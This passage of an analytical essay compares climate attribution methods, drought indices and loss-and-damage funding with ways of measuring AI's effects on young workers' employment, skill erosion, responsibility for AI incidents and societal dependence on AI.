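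Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

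Several rival explanations could explain the result of this comparison. Most of the estimates below come from a regression on firms with records since 2018. In that regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What the payroll data show |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of junior staff | Losses among the young where people use AI to automate tasks | Losses follow this pattern and shrink with age |
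| Higher interest rates | Losses in jobs sensitive to interest rates | Adjusting for this leaves the gap at 18 points |
| End of a boom in technology hiring | Losses mainly in technology firms and computer jobs | The gap is similar without them |
| Remote work makes juniors harder to train | Losses in jobs people can do from home | Adjusting for this leaves a gap of 15 points, and it also appears in other jobs |
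| Trouble in the market for graduates | Losses in jobs that require a degree | Adjusting for this leaves a gap of 9 points |

Education is the most serious rival explanation because it closely tracks exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Adjusting for education halves the estimate and raises its standard error from 3.6 to 5.3 points. Among firms with records since 2021, the adjustment more than doubles the standard error, and the remaining gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may also affect employment through education, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, just as holding grazing constant removes part of the effect of drought. They treat the estimates with and without this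 adjustment as the ends of a range.

The years before ChatGPT are the closest thing to a control period, but they were unstable. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. The pandemic therefore moved the gap by 13 points before ChatGPT was released, and the later fall is only about 1.4 times as large. But a simple return to normal should have ended in 2022, and the gap continued to widen for more than three years afterward.

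It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in a large national survey, where the interval included zero. The two sources closely matched for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect.

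### France and Canada

The Banque de France made a similar comparison in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. As in the United States, the change appears in who gets hired. The same rival explanations apply, because exposed jobs in France also tend to be office jobs for graduates.

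A Statistics Canada study, covered by the news site Head Topics in November 2026, reached a more sceptical conclusion. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A cause that affects both kinds of job, such as a weak economy, would explain this more simply than AI would. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the deterioration in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers compete for jobs as programmers or analysts, and the paper attributed part of the deterioration to the slowing economy.

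The Canadian results don't rule out a smaller effect of AI on top of the slowdown. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding work in them. But that period includes three years before ChatGPT, so the finding may have the same problem as the American data.

Together, the studies make it likely that young people in exposed occupations in the United States and France have done worse than their peers. AI is plausibly one of the causes, but its share is unknown. Economists can test whether the effect is zero, but they cannot test whether a scaling factor is consistent with one, as climate scientists can, because no accepted model predicts how many junior jobs a given amount of AI should remove.

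### Effects that reach everyone

Even a perfect comparison between occupations would miss part of what AI does. Suppose that the change in employment in group j is

Δⱼ = m + c + aeⱼ

where m is the effect of everything other than AI, eⱼ is the group's exposure, a is the effect of each unit of exposure, and c is the effect that AI has on every group alike. Subtracting a less exposed group from a more exposed one gives

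Δ₁ − Δ₀ = a(e₁ − e₀)

The subtraction removes m, which is its purpose, but it removes c as well. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

The employment gap between more and less exposed occupations can understate or overstate the jobs lost to AI. If two occupations each employ 100 young workers and AI eliminates ten jobs in each, the gap is zero even though 10% of the jobs are gone. If AI instead eliminates ten jobs only in the more exposed occupation, and six of the people who held them find work in the other, employment is 90 in the first and 106 in the second. The gap is then 15%, although total employment has fallen by only 2%.

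The second problem could well affect the American figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between levels of exposure, but a graduate who settles for a less exposed first job has not switched. They also warn that young people may have moved to firms outside the sample. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), states that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment.

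Climate scientists would have the same difficulty if they could only compare places. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so no country can serve as a control. They can estimate its global effect by using physics to work out what the planet would be like without it.

For the harms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, c may be the larger part. A nurse and a programmer would lose the same bargaining power if the state no longer needed their taxes. Comparing countries would capture more of c, but there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and people in most of them can use the same models.

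### What an AI fingerprint would need

A fingerprint is usable only if someone has dated and measured the driver. Exposure ratings do not provide those dates or measurements, because they describe what AI could do in an occupation rather than what it is doing. Firms are anonymous in ADP's records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which employers had adopted AI. They found that young workers in exposed jobs fared worst in the states where people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, most heavily, but those states may differ from the others in many ways.

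Counting the firms that use AI isn't enough either. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. DG Trésor described adoption that same year as modest. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. It would be better to record each month the share of decisions of a given kind, such as those on loan applications, in which AI made the recommendation.

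The fingerprint must also be a pattern that other causes would not produce. "Young people in office jobs do worse" is a poor one, since remote work and a weak market for graduates could both produce it. A staggered introduction of AI would give a much better one. For example, a health service could introduce AI in 40 clinics, ten each quarter, in random order. If AI erodes unaided skill, scores should start to fall in each clinic after its own starting date, fall further among doctors who use the AI more, and hold steady for procedures done without it. A new national guideline or a bad winter would affect all 40 clinics at about the same time. The health service should write these predictions down before it looks at the scores, just as climate scientists obtain their patterns from a model before they fit them to observations.

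The lottery also avoids a problem with studies of firms that choose to adopt AI. A firm may adopt it because it is already growing or already plans to cut staff, and its later employment would then reflect that growth or those plans as well as the effect of AI.

Even this design would detect only effects that differ between clinics. If medical schools across the country stopped teaching a skill because they expected AI to take it over, new doctors would be worse at it in all 40 clinics, and the comparison would not detect the loss. The health service would have to look for it in a long national series of unaided scores, and AI would be one of several possible causes of any decline.

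## Shares of loss and shares of responsibility

Proof that people have raised sea levels does not establish how much of the damage from a particular flood they caused, or which people were responsible. Scientists can estimate the human-caused share of the damage without naming anyone. A court needs to establish both the share and who was responsible before it can make a company pay.

### The fraction of attributable risk

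Let p₁ be the probability of a flood at least this high in a given year, and p₀ the probability in a world that people had not warmed. The *fraction of attributable risk* is

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

If warming has raised the yearly probability of a flood from 1% to 3%, the fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds. Out of 30 such floods in today's climate, ten would have happened without the warming. In 2003 Myles Allen proposed using this kind of calculation in liability claims. Under that approach, as Callahan and Mankin (2025) explain in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, those who caused the warming would be liable for two-thirds of the harm. Where a court asks only whether warming "more likely than not" caused a loss, the natural threshold is a doubling of the risk, because beyond that point the fraction exceeds one half.

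The fraction is negative for events that warming has made rarer. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* (2023) applied probabilities of this kind to 185 events. It attributed 75,139 deaths to warming in events that had become more likely and subtracted 14,187 in events that had become less likely. The net economic damage attributed to warming was $260.8 billion, 53% of the recorded damage.

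The fractions of risk attributed to different causes need not add up to one. Suppose a higher sea triples the risk of a flood from 1% to 3%, and the loss of a protective marsh triples it again to 9%. Restoring either the old sea level or the marsh would cut the risk from 9% to 3%, so each cause has a fraction of two-thirds. Together the fractions add up to 133%, so they can't be used as shares of a bill for the damage.

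### Rerunning Hurricane Sandy

The *storyline method* starts from a real event, such as a storm. Researchers keep the storm as it was, change only a factor whose effect they understand well, and work out how much less harm the storm would have done.

Hurricane Sandy flooded the coast around New York City in October 2012 and cost New York, New Jersey and Connecticut more than $62.5 billion. Researchers had found no evidence that warming made the storm stronger or its unusual track more likely. In *Economic damages from Hurricane Sandy attributable to sea level rise*, Strauss, Orton and colleagues (2021) therefore modeled the same storm with a lower sea level.

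They first had to estimate how much human-caused warming had raised the sea at New York. In one method, they added up the contributions of melting ice, expanding seawater and currents, and estimated the human share of each. In another, they modelled sea level from global temperature, with and without human-caused warming. Pooling the results, they estimated a rise of 9.6 cm since 1900, with a 90% range of 5.6 to 15.6 cm. They excluded sinking land, which also raises the water relative to the streets.

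Next they simulated the flood at the actual sea level, and again with the sea 4 to 24 cm lower. They converted the water depth in each city block into damage, using standard curves for 33 types of building. They used these results only to calculate what fraction of the damage the lower sea would have prevented, then applied that fraction to the costs the states had reported. A model that overestimated damage by 20% everywhere would therefore give the same answer.

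Human-caused sea-level rise accounted for 13% of the damage, or $8.1 billion, with a 90% range of $4.7 billion to $14.0 billion. It also extended the flood to about 71,000 more people. The water peaked at 2.5 to 4.2 metres in the damaged areas, so the 10 cm added by human-caused rise was 2–4% of its height. Its share of the damage was larger because damage to a building depends on the depth of water above the ground and rises steeply over the first few centimetres.

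The range reflects uncertainty about sea level but not errors in the flood and damage models. The simulated flood was typically off by 22 cm at individual points, more than twice the effect under study. But the same errors occur in both simulations and mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Strauss and colleagues tried two simpler versions of the model, which changed the attributable share by no more than a tenth.

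They regard their estimate as a lower bound on the effect of climate change because it excludes any influence of warming on the storm itself, any human-caused sea-level rise before 1900, and the longer-term effects on the economy. Sandy hit New York at close to the worst time and angle, so a different storm would probably have done less damage.

How good a storyline is depends on its counterfactual. *Social inequalities in climate change-attributed impacts of Hurricane Harvey* used the same approach for a 2017 storm in Texas, and presented separate results for two "best estimates" of the share of the rain due to climate change, 20% and 38%.

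### Why the two methods disagree

The fraction of attributable risk can differ greatly from a storyline's result for the same flood. Suppose the sea beside a walled town has risen by h = 10 cm, the scale of its yearly maximum water levels is s = 20 cm, and damage is proportional to how far the water rises above the wall. The flood formula derived earlier gives p₁/p₀ = exp(h/s) for rare floods, so the fraction is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, whatever the height of the flood.

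A storyline gives a different share for each flood. If water tops the wall by 5 cm, the wall would have held it back without the 10 cm rise, so the rise caused all the damage. A flood that tops the wall by 80 cm would still have topped it by 70 cm, so the rise caused one-eighth of the damage. The probability method treats a slightly lower flood as no flood at all, so it attributes too much of the damage from large floods to the rise and too little of the damage from small ones.

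Over many floods the errors cancel, and the damage-weighted average of the storyline shares in this example is also 39%. A government estimating its flood bill for the next century could use either method, but a court considering a single severe flood should prefer the storyline. The 53% may be too high for the 185 events in the global estimate, to the extent that they were unusually severe.

The storyline method is harder to apply to losses that either happen or don't. In August 2026 a flood in Nepal and China killed more than 1,400 people after a mountainside collapsed. The UN Development Coordination Office named a melting glacier as the trigger, so a slow change led to a sudden loss. Sandy would still have flooded New York if the sea had been lower, but a slope that has not thawed may not collapse at all. For losses like this, researchers need to estimate how much more likely warming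 made the collapse, or how many years earlier it happened because of warming.

### From one company's emissions to a loss

Dividing responsibility among emitters takes more steps of calculation, which Callahan and Mankin carried out for heat. They started with the carbon dioxide and methane traceable to 111 large fossil fuel producers, the "carbon majors". They used a simple climate model to simulate global temperature more than 1,000 times with all emissions, then repeated the simulations without one company's emissions. Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the warming by 2020.

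Callahan and Mankin used larger climate models to relate global warming to local heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of the year. They then applied an observed relationship between such heat and economic growth. In the tropics, each extra degree on those five days lowers the year's growth by more than one percentage point, although economies recover after two or three years. Lost income between 1991 and 2020 was $1.98 trillion greater with Chevron's emissions than without them, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 producers together, the difference was $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

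These figures depend partly on choices that are not scientific, such as the date from which to count emissions. A company responsible for 5% of global emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses. Counting the same share from 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of global warming, gives $3.3 trillion, and counting from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus, gives $2.5 trillion. The choice of date depends on whether a company should pay for harm it could not have foreseen.

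Studies must also choose whose emissions to count. Callahan and Mankin include both a company's own operations (scope 1) and the burning of the fuel it sells (scope 3), so a motorist's exhaust counts against the oil company. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, which covers 180 producers, does the same and describes this as a modelling choice that leaves wider questions of responsibility open. A study of motorists or countries could include the same emissions, so adding its results to these could count them twice.

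Researchers can also turn contributions into shares in more than one way. Callahan and Mankin use a *leave-one-out* calculation, which removes one emitter and keeps the rest. This matches the "but for" test common in liability law, which requires a claimant to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A *proportional* calculation gives each emitter a share of the loss equal to its share of the emissions.

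Suppose two companies have each raised the sea by 5 cm, and a sea wall fails once the rise reaches 8 cm. The wall would have held if either company had contributed nothing, so a leave-one-out calculation assigns the whole loss to each of them. If the wall instead fails at 4 cm, either company's 5 cm is enough to destroy it, and the same calculation assigns no loss to either. Proportional shares always add up to the whole loss, but they are one half each in both cases, so they do not show whether either company made a difference.

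For worldwide heat losses the choice matters less, because the losses rise almost in a straight line, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of global emissions since 1850. Losses from single events are harder to attribute. Callahan and Mankin attribute $3 billion of the losses from the 2003 heatwave in France to Chevron, with a range of $0.05 billion to $7.05 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the range includes a small gain. They declare the scientific case for climate liability "closed", but their cumulative estimates support that claim much better than their estimates for single events do.

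The relationship they use between heat and growth is also an average over many regions, so a county suing over its own hospital bills would need local evidence. They do not subtract the benefits of fossil energy. They argue that the companies have already been paid for those benefits, and that a medicine's usefulness does not excuse a manufacturer who hides its side effects.

### Courts and causation

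As of May 2025, few climate lawsuits anywhere had succeeded and none had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). Causation was only one obstacle. In 2018, a judge dismissed New York City's case against five oil companies, ruling that courts should not make climate policy. The better-known victories, such as the Urgenda Foundation's 2015 case against the Dutch government, were about cutting emissions, which does not require pricing a loss.

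In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. A state that claims reparation has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a wrongful act and its injury. The judges said that science can help determine whether climate change caused an event or trend, but that how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states has to be assessed case by case. They said this causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution but not impossible to establish.

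The opinion is not binding, concerns states rather than companies, and contains no formula for shares. Under the opinion, a state owes reparation only if it has committed a wrongful act, so a calculable contribution to warming is not enough by itself.

Governments had tried to keep liability out of the climate talks. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". This rules out claims based on that article, but the judges found that the climate treaties leave the general rules on state responsibility in force.

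### A fund that pays without finding fault

Another approach is to pay for losses without requiring proof of fault. Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which helps particularly vulnerable developing countries. Its mandate covers economic and non-economic losses from both extreme weather and slow-onset events, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Applicants do not have to show which country's emissions caused their losses. Contributions are voluntary (Climate Funds Update, 2026), so no country owes the fund a particular sum.

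For its start-up phase in 2025 and 2026, the board set aside $250 million for grants of $5 million to $20 million. According to the UNFCCC, at least half must go to small island states and the least developed countries. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the board agreed the money can go directly into a national government's budget. By mid-May, 27 contributors had pledged $822 million and paid in $456 million.

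Countries submitted 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion to the Loss and Damage Fund. The fund had $474 million on 7 July, of which only $196.5 million was available for new commitments (Palmuu, 2026, *Loss & Damage Fund*). The board had four requests ready in July, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, but did not consider them. It added $92 million to the start-up phase and $8 million for fees, which left about $96.5 million uncommitted. It also asked for a first package of projects for its meeting on 15–18 December (Hong, 2026, *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role*).

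At an emergency meeting in October, the UN climate fund's board provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal's recovery from the flood. Arasu (2026) reports in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* that Nepal's government put the cost at $4.7 billion. The grant would cover about 0.4% of that.

Governments discussed the fund again at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November 2026. Developing countries wanted instructions for rapid payments after a disaster and stronger language on money from rich countries. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final text includes neither. In that text, governments welcome the emergency meeting and encourage the board to learn from it. Governments also failed to agree on a broader "Antalya pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

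As of early December 2026, no money had gone to slow-onset losses. The board had not approved any of the ordinary requests, and the only money set aside for a particular loss was for a sudden flood, even if a melting glacier was the underlying cause. The December package may change this. A fund that does not assign fault avoids the arguments about start dates and scopes, but it has no debtor to pursue when the money runs short.

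### An outage made worse by lost skills

The Sandy method transfers fairly easily to a sudden failure of AI. None of the AI research discussed so far has used it this way, but the health ministry in the earlier example has already done most of the calculation. It kept the 2032 outage and the patients the same, and replaced the nurses' 14% error rate with the 2029 rate of 8%. On that storyline, the decline in skill accounts for 18 of the 42 injuries, or 43%.

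The fraction of attributable risk is the same here, 1 − 8/14, because a nurse either makes a serious mistake with a patient or doesn't.

As with Sandy, much of the uncertainty comes from the counterfactual. If the 2029 drill used 500 test cases, its 95% range is about 5.6% to 10.4%, and the attributable injuries range from 11 to 25. The ministry would also have to assume that nurses perform the same in a drill as in a real outage.

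Those 18 injuries are due to lost skill, which may have causes besides AI. Strauss and colleagues removed only the sea-level rise caused by human-driven warming. If a staggered introduction of the software showed that AI caused half of the six-point decline, the ministry should lower the error rate in its calculation by three points, to 11%. At that rate, the outage would have injured 33 patients, so nine of the 18 injuries would be attributable to AI's effect on skill.

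The ministry also has to state which alternative it is comparing with what happened. It could assume that the nurses' skill is restored, which keeps the software and its everyday benefits, or that the software is removed, which avoids the outage but brings back the mistakes the software prevents on ordinary days. The first comparison is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for regular practice, and the second to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

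### Developers, deployers and users

Dividing responsibility for those nine injuries is much harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so scientists can add up emissions and compare emitters. Delegation to AI has no such unit. One could count licence fees, queries or decisions made on the software's advice, but a thousand routine queries may erode less skill than ten difficult cases that a trainee never has to think through.

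Suppose the nurses would have kept their skill if the developer had made the software prompt them for their own judgement first, or if the hospital had held monthly drills. Either precaution would have prevented all nine injuries, so a leave-one-out calculation assigns nine to the developer and nine to the hospital. If both precautions had been needed to preserve the skill, neither party could have prevented the injuries alone, and the calculation would assign none to either. The two sea walls raised the same problem, but there the shares could be set in proportion to emissions, which isn't possible here.

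The *Shapley value*, from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could be added. It gives the developer and the hospital 4.5 injuries each in both cases. But an investigator using it has to know how much harm would have followed from every combination of precautions, and including nurses, managers and regulators creates dozens of combinations that nobody has observed. An equal split may also seem unfair if only the developer knew that the software eroded skill. Climate lawyers face the same issue of who knew about the harm when they choose a start date.

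An incident may draw no response even when the organisation responsible is known. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and looked for what happened afterwards. The developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use) were both known in 71.5% of cases, and in nearly 45% they were the same organisation. Yet cases with a single known organisation made up only 33% of the 48 incidents for which the database listed a response. Incidents in which neither party was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response.

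Richards and colleagues conclude that a known responsible party does not make a response more likely. Their figures should be read with caution, because the database's editors tagged reactions from parents, victims and legislators as well as from those responsible. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses from a developer or deployer. The deepfake cases therefore show public anger at having nobody to blame, rather than unknown developers coming forward. The incidents also come from mostly English-language news, and 48 is a small sample for finding patterns.

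When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it to their own practice. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an investigation within a month in a later case that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies in cases where another business had deployed their language models. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody answers for it. Richards and colleagues add that some contributors can hide others, as when a social media platform lets people post deepfakes anonymously.

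All of these incidents had a date and a news story. When a hospital's nurses slowly lose their skill, its patients have less evidence to cite, and the developer could plausibly blame the hospital for cancelling the drills.

A no-fault fund for such patients would avoid this dispute, because it would need evidence that lost skill had worsened the outage but would not have to divide the blame. To avoid the climate fund's shortage of money, a government could make contributions compulsory, for example through a levy on AI companies' revenue or on hospitals' spending on software. Neither levy would be based on how much skill a system erodes. That would be a serious defect in a court's calculation of damages, but a levy only has to raise enough money from roughly the right people.

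## Drought indices and indicators of dependence on AI

A compensation fund helps patients only after an outage has harmed them. To act earlier, a health ministry would need to know how dependent its hospitals had become on AI. No single instrument measures that dependence, and none measures drought either. Drought is a shortage of water compared with what a place normally has, and it may be in the rain, soil, rivers or wells.

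Drought agencies calculate indices. In UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles* (2021), an *indicator* is a variable such as rainfall or streamflow, and an *index* is a number computed from indicators to measure a drought's severity. A handbook from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists 50 of them. They differ partly because there are several kinds of drought. A meteorological drought is a lack of rain, an agricultural drought harms crops, a hydrological drought lowers rivers and reservoirs, and a socioeconomic drought leaves people short of goods that depend on water. A single dry spell can develop into all four kinds at different times.

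A drought has no obvious first day, so an agency chooses an index and a threshold and dates the drought from when the index crosses the threshold. A different index or threshold would give a different date.

### From rainfall to a score

The *Standardized Precipitation Index* (SPI) uses only rainfall. In 2011 the WMO's members recommended that every national weather service use it. The European Drought Observatory's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)* (2020) describes the calculation:

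1. Add up the rainfall over a chosen number of months, for example May to July. With three months, the result is called SPI-3.
2. Collect the totals for the same months in every year of a baseline, here 1981–2010.
3. Fit a gamma distribution to these totals. This is a lopsided curve that suits rainfall, which cannot fall below zero but is occasionally very high.
4. Use the curve to find the probability of a total as low as this year's.
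5. Find the value with the same probability in a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That value is the SPI.

Suppose the fitted curve has a mean of 200 mm and a standard deviation of 100 mm, and this year 68 mm fell. On that curve, 5% of years are as dry or drier, so the SPI is about −1.64, the 5th percentile of a standard normal distribution. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would instead give −1.32, which corresponds to the 9th percentile of a normal distribution and would make the dry year look nearly twice as common as it is.

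Months without any rain need a correction. If a fraction q of past periods had none, and G is the gamma distribution fitted to the rest, the probability in step 4 becomes

H(x) = q + (1 − q)G(x)

as ESMValTool's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, the manual of a climate software package, sets out. If 30% of past Julys were completely dry, another dry July has a probability of 0.3 and an SPI of −0.52, and no July can ever score lower. The index is therefore of little use in a desert or a dry season.

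The number of months over which the SPI is calculated matters as much as the threshold. The European Drought Observatory relates periods of one to three months to soil moisture and small streams, and periods of a year or more to reservoirs and groundwater. After a dry year, one wet month can bring SPI-1 above zero and restore soil moisture while SPI-12 is still at −2 and wells are still low.

The SPI also does not account for heat. The *Standardized Precipitation Evapotranspiration Index* (SPEI) replaces rainfall with rainfall minus potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate from soil and plants if the land were well watered. If a district gets its usual 200 mm of rain but a hot summer raises potential evapotranspiration from 150 to 190 mm, the balance falls from 50 to 10 mm. The SPI stays near zero while the SPEI turns negative, so the SPEI is better suited to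 measuring drought in a warming climate.

Both indices measure how unusual the conditions are for that place and season. Neither measures harm.

### A map that people draw

The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map that combines many indicators. Its *Drought Classification* gives the drought classes as percentile ranges. The last column follows from these ranges because, in an unchanging climate, a place should spend, for example, 2% of the time below its own 2nd percentile.

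| Class | Percentile | SPI or SPEI | Expected share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0, abnormally dry | 20–30 | −0.5 to −0.79 | 10% |
| D1, moderate drought | 10–20 | −0.8 to −1.29 | 10% |
| D2, severe drought | 5–10 | −1.3 to −1.59 | 5% |
| D3, extreme drought | 2–5 | −1.6 to −1.99 | 3% |
| D4, exceptional drought | 0–2 | −2.0 or less | 2% |

The names of drought classes are conventions. A Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) of −1.64 is an "extreme" drought on the American scale but only "very dry" on the European Drought Observatory's scale.

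Specialists from a university centre and two federal agencies take turns drawing the US Drought Monitor map, using judgement rather than a formula. Each starts from the previous week's map and consults more than 100 indicators, according to the Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026), along with reports from a network of over 450 experts. When the indicators conflict, the specialist drawing the map decides how much weight to give each. Winter snowpack, for instance, gets more weight in the West than in the East.

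Judgement lets the map's author discount a faulty gauge or a misleading indicator, but another author might draw a different map from the same data. Federal agencies also use the drought classes to decide when to release aid, so people have reasons to lobby. According to Dartmouth's *U.S. Drought-Monitoring System Outpaced by Climate Changes*, the material the experts compile includes "advocacy from local politicians and stakeholders".

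### Rain, then soil, then plants

Europe's *Combined Drought Indicator* follows fixed rules instead. Fioravanti, Toreti and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for monitoring agricultural drought in Europe*, describe how it sorts each cell of a 5 km grid every ten days. It has three main stages, in the order in which a drought usually damages crops:

- **Watch.** Rain is short, with SPI-3 below −1 or SPI-1 below −2.
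- **Warning.** Soil moisture, which a hydrological model estimates, is at least one standard deviation below normal.
- **Alert.** Satellites show plants absorbing unusually little light, again by at least one standard deviation, and rain or soil moisture is also below its threshold.

The condition on an alert matters because pests, hail or floods can also damage plants. A cell's class also depends on its class ten days earlier. A cell cannot go straight from drought to normal, and three recovery classes cover the period after rain returns but before the soil or plants have recovered.

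The order is approximate. A cell can reach alert without passing through warning, and dry soil doesn't start a new warning if recent rain has been clearly above normal.

Fioravanti and colleagues have had to correct false signals in their drought indicator. In early 2020 an older version showed severe dryness in parts of Finland, Norway and Sweden because its soil model handles snow poorly. Another showed alerts across central France that October, when the fields had been harvested and bare soil looked like dying crops. The current rules exclude soil moisture under snow and the state of crops outside the growing season. *Europe* (2026), a map from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), shows that version 4.1 was in use in August 2026.

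### Which years count as normal

Every score depends on its baseline, and the three parts of the European indicator use different baselines: 1981–2010 for rain, 1995 onwards for soil moisture, and 2012 onwards for vegetation. A vegetation score of −1 therefore means that conditions are unusual compared with a short, recent period that already included several severe droughts.

A new high is also more likely to occur by chance when the record is short. In early August 2025, drought affected 51.3% of Europe and the Mediterranean basin, the highest figure for those ten days since 2012, according to an AFP analysis on TerraDaily. With only 14 Augusts to compare, the latest would have a one in 14 chance of being the highest even if nothing were changing. Even in an unchanging climate, rainfall alone would put roughly a sixth of the area in drought on average, because SPI-3 is constructed to fall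 below −1 about 16% of the time.

A longer baseline gives a more precise drought index if the climate is stable. Hoylman, Bocinsky and Jencso (2022), in *Drought assessment has been outpaced by climate change*, simulated rainfall from a fixed distribution and found a typical SPI error of 0.16 with 30 years of data and 0.08 with 90. When they let the distribution change as it had at a weather station in Clemson, South Carolina, the error rose from 0.18 with 30 years to 0.49 with 90, because the older years no longer described the current climate. An error of 0.49 is about the width of the American class for moderate drought. Hoylman and colleagues recommend a recent 30-year baseline rather than the conventionally advised 60 years or more.

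The thresholds on the American drought map have stayed the same while the climate has changed. As a result, some places in the West spent up to 18% of 2000–2022 in exceptional drought, nine times the expected share, according to *Emerging climate trends make monitoring drought more complex* (2024) from NIDIS, the US government's drought information service. Justin Mankin, who directed the study behind this figure, asked what use decision-makers have for a map "that is red everywhere all of the time" (quoted by Dartmouth).

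A baseline that keeps moving can hide a gradual decline. Suppose rainfall falls by 0.02 standard deviations every year. The average of the previous 30 years is centred 15.5 years back, so a typical year scores about −0.3 (15.5 × 0.02 standard deviations below that average). After a century, when rainfall has fallen by two standard deviations, a typical year still scores −0.3, whereas it would score −2 against a fixed baseline from before the decline.

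Hoylman and colleagues are right about emergencies, because a farmer who has adapted to a drier climate needs to know whether this year is bad by current standards. Tracking the long-term decline requires a fixed baseline, and an agency can publish both measures.

### Weights, and whether the index tracks harm

Averaging indicators lets a good score cancel a bad one. If rain and rivers each score +1 and soil moisture scores −2, the average is zero, though crops may be failing. The *Special section on drought* in a UN assessment of global disaster risk avoids this when it measures exposure. It counts a region as highly exposed if even one kind of asset, such as rain-fed crops, is abundant there.

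The best check on any index is whether it tracks actual losses. Fioravanti and colleagues compared their maps with the SPEI for summer 2022 and found very similar patterns, but both depend heavily on rainfall, so their agreement is weak evidence that the maps track crop losses. Earlier checks against three major droughts found that the stages followed a realistic sequence. *A quantitative analysis to objectively appraise drought indicators and model drought impacts* found no consensus on which indicator best represents impacts in any sector, and little evidence on which thresholds matter.

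The main obstacle to testing a drought index is the uneven record of impacts, which European researchers take from an inventory of written reports. *An event-oriented database of meteorological droughts in Europe based on spatio-temporal clustering* notes that the droughts of 1996 and 2002 were similar in size to those of 2003 and 2018 but have far fewer reported impacts, possibly because the inventory covers northern and eastern countries poorly. An index that measured the 1996 drought correctly could therefore still fail a test against reported impacts.

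Drought indices are informative about impacts where reports of those impacts are plentiful. In *Comparing drought indicators and negative impacts for the 2018–19 Central European drought*, Shyrokaya, Di Baldassarre and colleagues found significant relationships between indicators and impacts, but these relationships differed between regions and changed over time. A threshold that works for farms in one region may therefore be wrong for farms in another.

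### Proposed metrics for AI

Researchers have proposed many indicators of dependence on AI, but little data exists for them. Kulveit and colleagues group theirs by the system in which people might lose influence. Their economic metrics include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), its share of major corporate decisions, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

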